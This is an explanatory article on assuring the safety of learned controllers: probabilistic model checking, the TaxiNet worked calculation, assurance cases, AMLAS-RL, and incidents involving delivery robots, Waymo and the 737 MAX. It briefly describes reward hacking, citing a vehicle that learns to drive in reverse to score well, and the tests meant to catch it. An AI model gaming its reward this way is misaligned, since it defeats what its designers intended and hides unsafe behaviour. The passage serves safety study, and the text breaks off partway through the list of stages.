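# Assuring the Safety of Learned Controllers: What Is Needed Beyond Probabilistic Verification

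## Learned controllers, verification and assurance cases

A learned controller is a component that repeatedly chooses actions in response to sensor readings, and whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that steers a car, a program that recommends a patient's next drug dose, and software that drives a delivery robot along a sidewalk. The controller's policy is its mapping from observations to actions. The controller, its sensors and its physical surroundings form a closed loop, in which each action changes what the sensors detect next.

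Delivery robots already share the sidewalk with pedestrians, and McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complained that they too often fail to follow the rules of the road or the sidewalk. Engineers have tools that can calculate how likely a controller is to fail, at least within a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings. Whether a low calculated probability of failure justifies calling the robot on the street safe is a separate question.

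### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and repeats the cycle from the new state. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over the available actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and shift the policy towards actions with higher Q.

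*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example, a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. Its policy converts 48 range readings (sixteen directions each for the goal, for zones that could damage the cargo, and for an obstacle) into two wheel speeds. The vehicle receives a reward for getting closer to the goal. It loses 0.1 for each time step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. One network learns to estimate returns and a second learns to choose actions with high estimated returns, without a hand-written rule for going round the obstacle.

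That reward also does not specify how safe is safe enough. The requirements are stated separately: the vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, collide in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Training increases the return, but a policy with a high return may not meet these requirements, so it has to be checked against them. In reward hacking, a policy scores well on the reward function by behaving in ways nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns always to drive in reverse. The vehicle scores well, but its cargo may be damaged because the reward function does not account for how the vehicle carries it.

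### Why feedback makes a controller hard to judge

A controller's error changes its next input, whereas an image classifier's error doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. Suppose a vehicle's controller picks a bad action once in a thousand steps and, for now, that these errors are independent. Over a 250-step mission, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. The chance of harm can't be inferred from this per-step accuracy. It could be far lower than 22%, since the vehicle can recover from most errors, or higher, because one error can carry the vehicle into a situation that training seldom covered, where the next choice is likely to be worse.

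So Imrie and colleagues recommend judging whole sequences of steps instead of single state-action pairs. They also give the more basic reason that usually nobody knows beforehand which action is right in a given state, since finding that out is the purpose of the training.

Even before machine learning, control systems could fail through the interaction of parts that each worked as designed. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe a driverless car with three such parts: a planner that draws the path, a safety system that brakes hard when the car strays from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits how fast the wheels can turn at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit takes the car wide of the path and the safety system brakes. The steering limit is stricter still at the lower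 speed, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. If the control loop includes a learned policy, engineers can't foresee such a fault by reading the policy's rules.

### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means checking that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated requirement. Validation means checking that the requirement and the system are right for the actual use and users. Certification is an authority's decision, based on evidence the maker supplies, that a product may enter service.

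Suppose a delivery robot has one written requirement for crossings, which is to stay off the roadway until the way is clear. The developers test it thoroughly and prove, in a model, that it never enters the road early. The robot meets the requirement by waiting in the curb ramp, the short slope that joins sidewalk to street, and so traps a wheelchair user who is halfway across the road in traffic. Somebody had to ask who else needs the ramp to find this problem, because more verification against the same requirement would never have revealed it.

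Something close to it happened in Pittsburgh in October 2019. *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (The Pitt News, 2019) reports that a robot waiting at a curb ramp trapped Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, in the road. The university paused its trial less than two hours after she posted about it. Starship, the robot's maker, said that its robots are meant to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that intersection. On the company's account, the requirement was right and the execution was wrong, so the example is imperfect. But Ackerman doubted that there was any good place for the robot to wait, and if she was right, the requirement was also at fault. Starship had tested its robots with disability organisations beforehand, so consulting the people affected was evidently not enough.

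Even extremely rigorous verification is limited by the properties and the model it uses. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define correctness only relative to the properties someone wrote down, and they note that a proof covers the model and not the actual system. The written properties can also contradict each other, as in their example from two official Singapore driving handbooks. One advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and the other forbids crossing a double white line, so a car on a narrow road cannot obey both.

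Probabilistic verification is the same kind of method, but it produces a number instead of a yes or no. Typically, a program called a model checker takes a Markov chain (a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them) and computes the probability that the system violates the requirement.

Certifying authorities want more than that number, though their rules do include probabilities. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) explains that in American aviation the regulator and the manufacturer first agree which regulations apply to a new aircraft, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance. Failures that could prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that none is expected during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. For the approval of driverless vehicles in Europe, the European Commission's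 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original wording, counts a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rushby divides it into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument usually breaks the claim into smaller and smaller claims until each is supported directly by evidence such as a test report or a proof.

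In an assurance case, context specifies what the words in a claim refer to, and an assumption is something that must hold for a step in the argument to work. Rushby gives the example of arguing that an aircraft part is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. This step works only if there is no fourth mode.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, sets out a short case for an insulin pump, and a delivery robot's can follow the same shape:

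1. Claim: the robot is acceptably safe for carrying parcels on the sidewalks of one university campus.
2. Context: "the robot" means this hardware with this version of the software, and "acceptably safe" means that the operator has reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable.
3. Argument: the claim holds if the operator has dealt with each hazard on the list, such as striking a pedestrian, rolling into traffic or blocking a curb ramp.
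4. Evidence: a calculated collision probability, braking tests on wet ground, and trials with wheelchair users.
5. Assumption: the list of hazards is complete, and the campus stays much as it was during the trials.

The output of probabilistic verification is one item in the fourth line. It supports a smaller claim about one hazard and has no bearing on the others. It also needs support, since a reader of the case will want to know why they should trust the model behind the calculation. Hawkins separates risk arguments, which show that the developers have controlled a hazard, from confidence arguments, which show that the evidence for this is sound. He thinks that when writers mix the two, the core argument becomes hard to find among all the material.

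The steps are usually what Rushby calls inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly supports the claim without proving it. They can also become invalid over time. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) outlined an early safety case for reinforcement learning, with "acceptably safe" as its top claim, and pointed out that a conventional case remains valid only while its predictions about the system and its environment hold. They had in mind controllers that keep learning in service, for which those predictions are least reliable. A policy that is fixed after training avoids that problem, but the campus around it can still change.

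### Why engineers adopted such cases, and where older standards fall short

Early safety law named particular dangers and remedies. After 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in 1862, when a broken beam blocked the only shaft, Britain required every mine seam to have at least two outlets. Such rules work well to prevent past accidents from recurring, but they do much less to make a new kind of machine safe.

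A British government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The idea gained force after an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988. The inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and Rushby reports that the industry's reportable accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade of their adoption, though other changes in those years may explain part of the drop. The practice of including an explicit argument in a safety case came from the nuclear industry. In the late 1970s, British engineers had to fit a computer-based shutdown system into a reactor's safety case, found no good way to do so, and began to require a written account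 of how the evidence met the goals.

A safety case guarantees little by itself. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Hawkins concludes from Haddon-Cave's report that a case written to confirm that a system is safe tends to miss the ways it is unsafe.

Aviation software is assured differently, through guidelines that specify what developers must accomplish. The current document, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers must elaborate requirements into specifications and then into code, and be able to trace each requirement to the code and the tests. According to Rushby, as of 2015 no serious aeroplane incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements that the software carried out. The curb-ramp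 robot's failure would also stem from faulty requirements.

Tracing a requirement depends on having something at a lower level to trace it to. In a trained component, representative data sets replace the detailed software specification (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*). The goods vehicle still has requirements about arriving and not colliding, and its engineers can test them on the vehicle as a whole. But no intermediate specification connects those requirements to the network's weights, so the engineers cannot say which requirement a given weight implements.

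*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) therefore judges requirement-driven certification unsuitable for AI-based systems. It describes learning assurance, the replacement that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing. The evidence would include robustness tests, performance monitoring and controls on how developers collect and label data, along with the familiar requirements, verification and validation. Paterson and colleagues propose AMLAS, a method for building a safety case alongside a trained component. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which also take a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Makers must support their case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN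 News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

### The operational design domain

All of these approaches need an operational design domain, which states where the system is supposed to work. The European Commission defines it as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The campus robot's domain might be limited to mapped sidewalks in daylight, with no snow, at walking pace or slower.

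The domain defines which conditions a safety claim covers, but the probability of failure also depends on how often each of those conditions occurs. Two campuses can both fall within the robot's domain even if one has ten times as many crossings.

Imrie and colleagues' vehicle met its goal-reaching requirement on average, but spent too long in unsafe zones when it started near the obstacle. With vehicle, goal and obstacle placed at random, model checking gave a 60.4% probability of reaching the goal, against a required 60%. The verification team also ran 250 trials that started within 0.3 metres of the obstacle, which the random placement allows. The vehicle reached the goal in 57.6% of these trials. That shortfall is weak evidence by itself, because the sampling error on 250 trials is about three percentage points. But average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, compared with 15.5 in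 the team's random trials and a limit of 20. The 60.4% figure averages over easy and hard starts, whereas a customer whose loading bay is beside an obstacle would have only hard starts.

Suppose a tool calculates a far lower probability, less than one in a million per mission, that a delivery robot will violate its safety requirement. That figure applies to one requirement in one model and depends on someone's estimates. It doesn't cover the code that actually runs, the people around the robot, or changes over the next year. What else must be true before anyone can call the robot safe?

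## What a probabilistic guarantee says about a learned controller

A calculated probability of failure usually comes from a discrete-time Markov chain. This consists of a set of states S, a starting state s₀, and, for every pair of states, a probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ at the next step. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future, such as how much battery charge has been used.

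A Markov decision process adds a choice of actions to a Markov chain. Each state offers one or more actions, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of ending up in s′ after taking action a in s. Once a policy assigns an action to every state, the decision process becomes a Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) calls this the chain induced by the policy. The policy can be a hand-written table or a trained neural network.

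### Asking for the probability of an error

Engineers write the requirement in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual operators. F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, G φ that it holds now and at every later step, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. The query P=?[F error] gives the probability that the chain ever enters a state labelled "error". Engineers call this a reachability property. Writing F≤200 instead of F limits the query to the first 200 steps, and replacing "=?" with "≤0.05" turns it into a yes-or-no requirement.

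To answer the query, a model checker finds a number x(s) for each state, the probability of reaching an error from there:

- x(s) = 1 if s is an error state;
- x(s) = 0 if no path from s leads to an error;
- otherwise x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, build the chain from a short program and solve these equations. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. From state 0, action a₀ leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to the goal with probability 0.3. Action a₁ leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to failure with probability 0.6. State 1 has only one action, which reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, so the failure probability from state 1 is x(1) = 0.2. A policy that picks a₀ fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and one that picks a₁ fails with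 probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A model checker can also find these two extremes without being given a policy. The queries Pmin and Pmax return the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce, here 0.14 and 0.68. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses Pmin and Pmax as yardsticks for policies written by language models.

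### Exact calculation on a trained policy

Gross did the same calculation at full size for a neural network that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, so ordering too many wastes them and ordering too few endangers patients. The decision process has 1,684,220 states, each recording the weekday, the pending order and the number of units of each age. Gross's tool starts from the initial state, queries the network for an order, adds only the states that can follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. The resulting chain has 5,209 states.

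Storm then found a 2.9% chance that the stock runs out within 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps per day. This figure accounts for every sequence of demand that the model allows, with no sampling. Using an "until" query, Storm also found that in about half of these stockouts the stock stays at five units or more until it hits zero, so a manager who relies on a low-stock warning would get none.

The network compares less favorably with the best possible policy, which Storm found by solving the full decision process and which runs out with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. Gross argues that the network is still useful because solving the full process becomes infeasible as the stock limit grows or the age classes get finer, whereas the chain of a single policy stays manageable for longer.

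Storm's "exact" results are normally approximations, because it solves the equations in repeated steps, to a default precision of 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1 for a children's board game, the computed chance of winning fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

The method's main limits are that it needs a finite list of states and a probability for every transition. A drone's position, attitude and velocities make up twelve continuous variables. Dividing each into only ten bands would give a trillion states.

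### Simulation instead of calculation

Statistical model checking does not require listing every state. A program simulates many random runs, counts the failures, and puts a confidence interval around the observed failure rate. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with one common formula and at most 9,701 with a more efficient one.

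They also found that, of ten tools that can choose the number of runs to reach a requested precision, only two used a method with a proven guarantee. The intervals from the other eight can miss the true value more often than the stated confidence allows.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, used simulation to test neural controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a four-rotor drone. They certified controllers, with 99% confidence, as having at most a 1% probability of breaking a safety limit or falling short of a minimum performance level. On the drone, four controllers trained with standard reinforcement-learning methods broke the limits in 5% to 48% of scenarios, even within the smaller of two sets of starting states. Curcio and colleagues' own controllers passed, even on a set of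 starting states 224 times larger than the one a conventional mathematical proof could certify for a simple linear controller.

The certificate applies to runs of limited length in scenarios drawn from a particular distribution, with starting states sampled evenly from a specified region. When a controller fails the check, the method retrains it on the failures and checks it again with fresh scenarios. A bad controller has up to a 1% chance of passing any one check, so over many rounds the chance that one passes can exceed 1%. Curcio and colleagues apply the full 99% confidence to the final controller, but a strict accounting would divide the permitted 1% chance of error among all the attempts.

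Simulation also requires many runs when failures are rare. About 459 runs without a failure are enough to support the claim, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is at most 1%. Supporting a bound of one in a million at the same confidence would take about 4.6 million.

### Bounds on the network alone

Another family of methods leaves out the surroundings. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call them step-wise because they examine one decision at a time. Their example is a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The engineer defines X as the set of sensor readings that differ from the true reading by at most a fixed amount of noise, then checks whether the network chooses "forward" for any reading in X.

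One way to answer is to search for such a reading with a logic solver, which either finds one or proves that none exists. The other is to pass the whole set X through the network layer by layer, computing an upper and lower bound on each value. If the final bounds rule out "forward", the network is safe on all of X, which sampling could never fully cover because X is infinite. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the program splits X into smaller pieces and tries again. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

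Such a proof doesn't involve probability or require a model of the street. But without that model, it can't establish that the robot avoids collisions, which depends on whole sequences of steps.

Some newer methods map the whole region of inputs where a network produces unsafe outputs, which helps engineers decide where to retrain it. On one collision-avoidance benchmark, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method that Marzari helped develop covered about 90% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

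As of July 2026, the survey rates step-wise checking as the most mature kind. The better tools scale well on small fully connected networks for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Checking whole runs is much harder because the number of states grows so quickly, and there are no standard benchmarks for it. Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory, transformers (the architecture behind large language models), teams of agents, and rare failures over long periods as open problems. Engineers who can't prove anything about whole runs can still use falsification, a directed search for a failing run. It can find bugs, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the controller is safe.

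### TaxiNet: from images to a Markov chain

Exact calculation seems infeasible when a controller's input comes from a camera, because no model checker could list all the possible pictures. For example, Boeing's experimental taxiing system steers an aeroplane along the centre line of a taxiway using a 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet. The network takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels, which is 216,000 numbers, and estimates the aeroplane's distance from the line in metres and the angle at which it points.

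Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, got round this by replacing the camera and the network with a table of the network's mistakes. They took 11,108 images for which the true position and heading were known, sorted positions into five bands and headings into three, and counted how often TaxiNet put each image in each band. Such a table is called a confusion matrix. The one for heading is:

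| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. When the aeroplane points straight ahead, the estimate is "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. When it points right, TaxiNet gets the heading correct barely half the time.

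The rest of the chain is much simpler. Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote nine steering rules, one for each combination of estimated side (centre, left or right) and estimated heading, and a small set of rules for how the aeroplane moves after each action. Perception is therefore the only learned part of the loop. Boeing supplied the two safety requirements, that the aeroplane must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line and must never turn more than 35 degrees from it. Each became a reachability property of the form P=?[F error].

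### Two control steps by hand

The published listing is short enough to work through with a calculator. According to the position matrix, when the aeroplane is on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet places it on the line with probability 0.842, to the left with probability 0.010 and to the right with probability 0.148.

The controller steers right in two cases. In the first, the aeroplane seems to be on the line but pointing left. In the second, it seems to be left of the line and pointing either straight or left. The chance of steering right is therefore

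0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.

An aeroplane that is exactly where it should be turns right about 27% of the time, left about 12%, and goes straight the remaining 61%.

After a right turn, the aeroplane is right of the line and pointing right. A second right turn takes it past the 35-degree limit. From this new position TaxiNet places it on the line with probability 0.339 and to the left with probability 0.001, and estimates its heading as straight with probability 0.377 and as left with probability 0.107. The same two cases give

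0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368.

Multiplying the two results gives 0.266 × 0.0368 = 0.0098. Two left turns in a row add only about 0.0000052, because TaxiNet almost never gets the heading wrong when the aeroplane is pointing left. The total chance of a heading error at the second step is therefore about 0.98%.

Leaving the taxiway takes at least three moves in this model. Continuing the calculation gives about a 0.91% chance of leaving by the third move, again almost entirely on the right-hand side. PRISM does the same arithmetic for longer runs, and took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

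### A guard that rejects doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time guard, a check that decides whether to use an image. They had extracted its rules from TaxiNet's internal activity on a separate set of 5,554 images. Each rule is a list of conditions on particular neurons' values that were all met, in that set, only when the network's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule with eight conditions caught 755 bad estimates with no false alarms. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

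Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the guard. Among those, 76% of headings were correct, compared with about 70% on the full set, and the share of correct positions rose from about 62% to 66%. The guard helped most with the mistake that matters most, seeing an aeroplane that points right as pointing left, which fell from 10.7% to 4.8%. Repeating the two-step calculation with the guarded matrices gives a heading error of about 0.43%, less than half the earlier figure.

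The calculated risk of aborting is tiny because the chain treats each new picture as independent of the earlier ones. Under that assumption, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But a second picture taken from the same spot in the same light is likely to have the same fault as the first, so the real risk could be far higher.

### How certain the transition probabilities are

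The 0.98% was calculated as if every fraction in the matrices were the true rate, but the fractions are estimates from finite samples. Small errors in such estimates can change the result a lot. In Volk and colleagues' board game, the best chance of winning is 0.63 if each face of the die has a probability of exactly 1/6, but it can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80 if each face's probability can lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36.

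Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the TaxiNet results. FACT first derives a formula for the probability of an error, with the unknown transition probabilities as variables, and then uses the image counts to find a plausible range for its value. FACT was far slower than PRISM. Within a two-hour limit, they could not get beyond a length setting of four steps, which in their code means three moves of the aeroplane. The results for longer runs, which would be more useful to an operator, therefore have no confidence intervals.

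To get that far, they had to leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 images of an aeroplane pointing left led to an estimate of "right", so that mistake has a probability of zero in the chain and can never happen in the PRISM calculation. But 2,101 images without this mistake don't show that it is impossible. Statistical methods can bound how common an unseen event might be. In the one case that FACT could handle both with and without the unseen transitions, including them made very little difference to the interval, which is reassuring for this model over a run of two moves.

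In the listing for the unguarded intervals, two counts, 604 and 40, are in the opposite order from the confusion matrix, which also appears to be a slip. The guarded version has them in the right order. As printed, the unguarded code describes a network that mistakes a centred aeroplane for one on the left in 14.8% of images and for one on the right in 1.0%, but the data show the reverse. The swap would raise the two-step chance of a heading error from 0.98% to about 1.5%. If FACT ran the code as printed, the unguarded intervals were computed for a different chain from the one PRISM analysed.

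### The object that the proof is about

The result of the hand calculation is conditional. It assumes that an aeroplane starts on the centre line heading straight, that its estimated position and estimated heading are drawn separately at random at every step, at the rates counted in the 11,108 images, and that it steers and moves by the rules in the listing. Under these assumptions, the probability that the aeroplane has turned past 35 degrees after two moves is 0.98%.

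This is a theorem about the chain, and nothing that happens on a real taxiway could make it false. The chain represents TaxiNet only by its confusion matrices, so any other network with the same matrices, or a human spotter calling out positions with the same error rates, would get the same number.

The number applies to the actual system only if two assumptions stated by Păsăreanu and colleagues hold. The distribution of images must stay fixed over time, and the test images must be representative, meaning independent draws from that distribution. They call relaxing these assumptions challenging but important. Changes in light could break both assumptions, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives TaxiNet separate matrices for bright and dark conditions. Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled errors in position and heading as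 independent to keep the chain simple, and they say a joint matrix would be more precise.

The steering rules and the rules of motion need separate justification because they come from the study, not from Boeing's aircraft. The model of motion does not include speed, and a step has no fixed length in seconds or metres. Converting a 0.98% chance in two steps into a risk per taxi run therefore requires measuring how far the aeroplane travels between steering decisions.

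## The premises between a verified probability and a safe system

Suppose a model checker shows that, inside a model, a delivery robot violates its requirement with probability at most p per mission. The operator wants to conclude that the robot is acceptably safe on the street. That conclusion needs six more things to be true:

1. Requirement: a robot that keeps to the written requirement avoids the harms people care about, and p is low enough for harms of that kind.
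2. Model: the model represents the conditions in which the robot will work.
3. Estimates: the probabilities in the model are close enough to the real ones for the bound p to hold.
4. Implementation: the software and hardware in service behave like the policy that the analysts checked.
5. People: operators, remote staff and passers-by act as the analysis assumes.
6. Persistence: the other five premises stay true for as long as the robot is in service.

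The grouping and the order are this reference's own and do not come from any standard.

Once p is small, doubt about the premises usually matters more than p does. Let q be the probability that at least one of the six premises is false. The probability that harm occurs while all six are true is at most p, and the probability that it occurs while at least one is false is at most q, so the total probability of harm is at most p + q. If p is one in a million and q is 1%, the bound is 1.0001%, and cutting p to one in a billion only lowers it to 1.0000001%. The bound is pessimistic because a false premise often does no harm, but we can't tell how often from the calculation of p.

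### How each premise can fail

A system can meet its requirement and still cause harm that the requirement doesn't cover. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, its users found that the tool could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed. The tool could do this and still meet a requirement that only limits wrong classifications. It is a classifier, but a controller's requirement can have the same kind of gap, as with Imrie and colleagues' hypothetical vehicle that always drives in reverse. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, is meant to find such gaps before deployment.

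The model can also leave out something that happens on real roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled thousands of them after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. If a model of freeway driving has no closed ramps, the probability it yields applies only to freeways whose ramps are all open. Waymo may not have made this mistake, since its engineers could have modelled closures but misjudged how well the cars would recognise them. Simulation has the same weakness, and Curcio and colleagues warn that conclusions from simulated tests depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover the real ones.

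Even if the model has the right states, its transition probabilities may be wrong. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) plans a drone's flight through turbulence to a goal, past obstacles. The distribution of the turbulence is unknown, so the planner estimates the transition probabilities from a sample of gusts. One version of the model uses raw fractions, so if 30 of 100 gusts push the drone into a region, the probability is 0.3. The other gives each probability an interval, and PRISM computes the policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching the goal. In 10,000 simulated flights at each sample size, the policy based on raw fractions reached the goal much less often than PRISM had calculated, while the interval-based policy reached it at least as often as guaranteed. Part of the reason is presumably that a planner that maximizes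 the estimated probability of success tends to pick actions whose chances the sample overstates.

Suppose, for example, that all 100 sampled gusts leave the drone in the intended region. The raw fraction is 1, so the move looks certain. At 99% confidence, the study's formula gives an interval whose lower end x solves x¹⁰⁰ = 0.01/200, so x = 0.906. After ten such moves, the raw fractions still give a probability of 1, but the lower ends multiply to 0.37. The drone's policy came from a planner, not training, but uncertain estimates would also affect the calculated risk of a trained policy.

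Analysts can also check one version of the software while another goes into service. On Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, a program called MCAS could push the nose down automatically. Boeing designed it for high-speed turns and later modified it for low speeds. JATR (2019), an international panel's review of the aircraft's certification, reports that MCAS changed from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one, and that the possible consequences of this change were not addressed. Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments on the updated logic, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS was conventional software, but developers create the same problem when they retrain a network after verifying it.

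The 737 MAX assessments also relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots could react. Certification rules treat certain failures as catastrophic if pilots need at least 10 seconds to counter them. Boeing decided that pilots could react to an MCAS failure in 4 seconds or less, and Aviation Week says this helped put the failure in a less severe category.

In a more recent case, on January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. These details are preliminary and come from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).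 A month earlier, Waymo had told regulators it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In this incident a person gave the wrong answer, and a model that assumes remote assistants are always right would count the decision to ask for help as safe.

Premises that hold at launch can become false later without anyone changing the car. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request remote confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up these checks early in its deployment, when they worked in smaller outages, and is now adapting them to its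 current scale. Bragg and Habli recommend monitoring a system for signs that its safety constraints are eroding, because accident records show the problem only after an accident. The length of the queue for remote confirmation would have been one such sign.

### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

Several of these premises appear as explicit claims in AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a safety-case method. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version at the University of York in 2021, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. For each of its six stages, AMLAS provides an argument pattern, a template that engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

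AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, but engineers have also used it on a reinforcement-learning system, the AI Clinician. This system recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists it among the published applications of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues report that setting the scope and the safety requirements was a significant challenge, and that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would count as unsafe. They still list reinforcement learning among the methods for which AMLAS needs further adaptation.

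Imrie and colleagues supply that adaptation, AMLAS-RL, and demonstrate it on their goods vehicle. The six stages, with Paterson and colleagues' example of a network that detects stop signs for comparison, are:

1. Safety scoping. Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's job, and decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. AMLAS-RL leaves this stage unchanged. For the vehicle, a structured hazard study found that about 20 steps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, put the cargo at substantial risk.
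2. Requirements. The stop-sign network must correctly detect any sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. Engineers translate this into a score they can measure on the network, and demand the same score in rain, fog and glare. The vehicle's policy needs no translation, because it has full control and its requirements are the vehicle's own. A policy that only steered would probably need some.
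3. Data. AMLAS asks for relevant, accurate, balanced and complete data, in separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL replaces the three sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four properties then apply to whatever produces the agent's experience. A simulator, for example, has to reproduce real dynamics and cover the operating environment.
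4. Learning. Developers train candidate networks, record their design choices in a log, and select a candidate that passes the internal tests. With reinforcement learning, the log must include the reward function.
5. Verification. The chosen network faces tests that played no part in its development, and formal methods where they are feasible. AMLAS-RL directs these tests towards potentially unsafe situations and signs of reward hacking, since a high reward can hide both.
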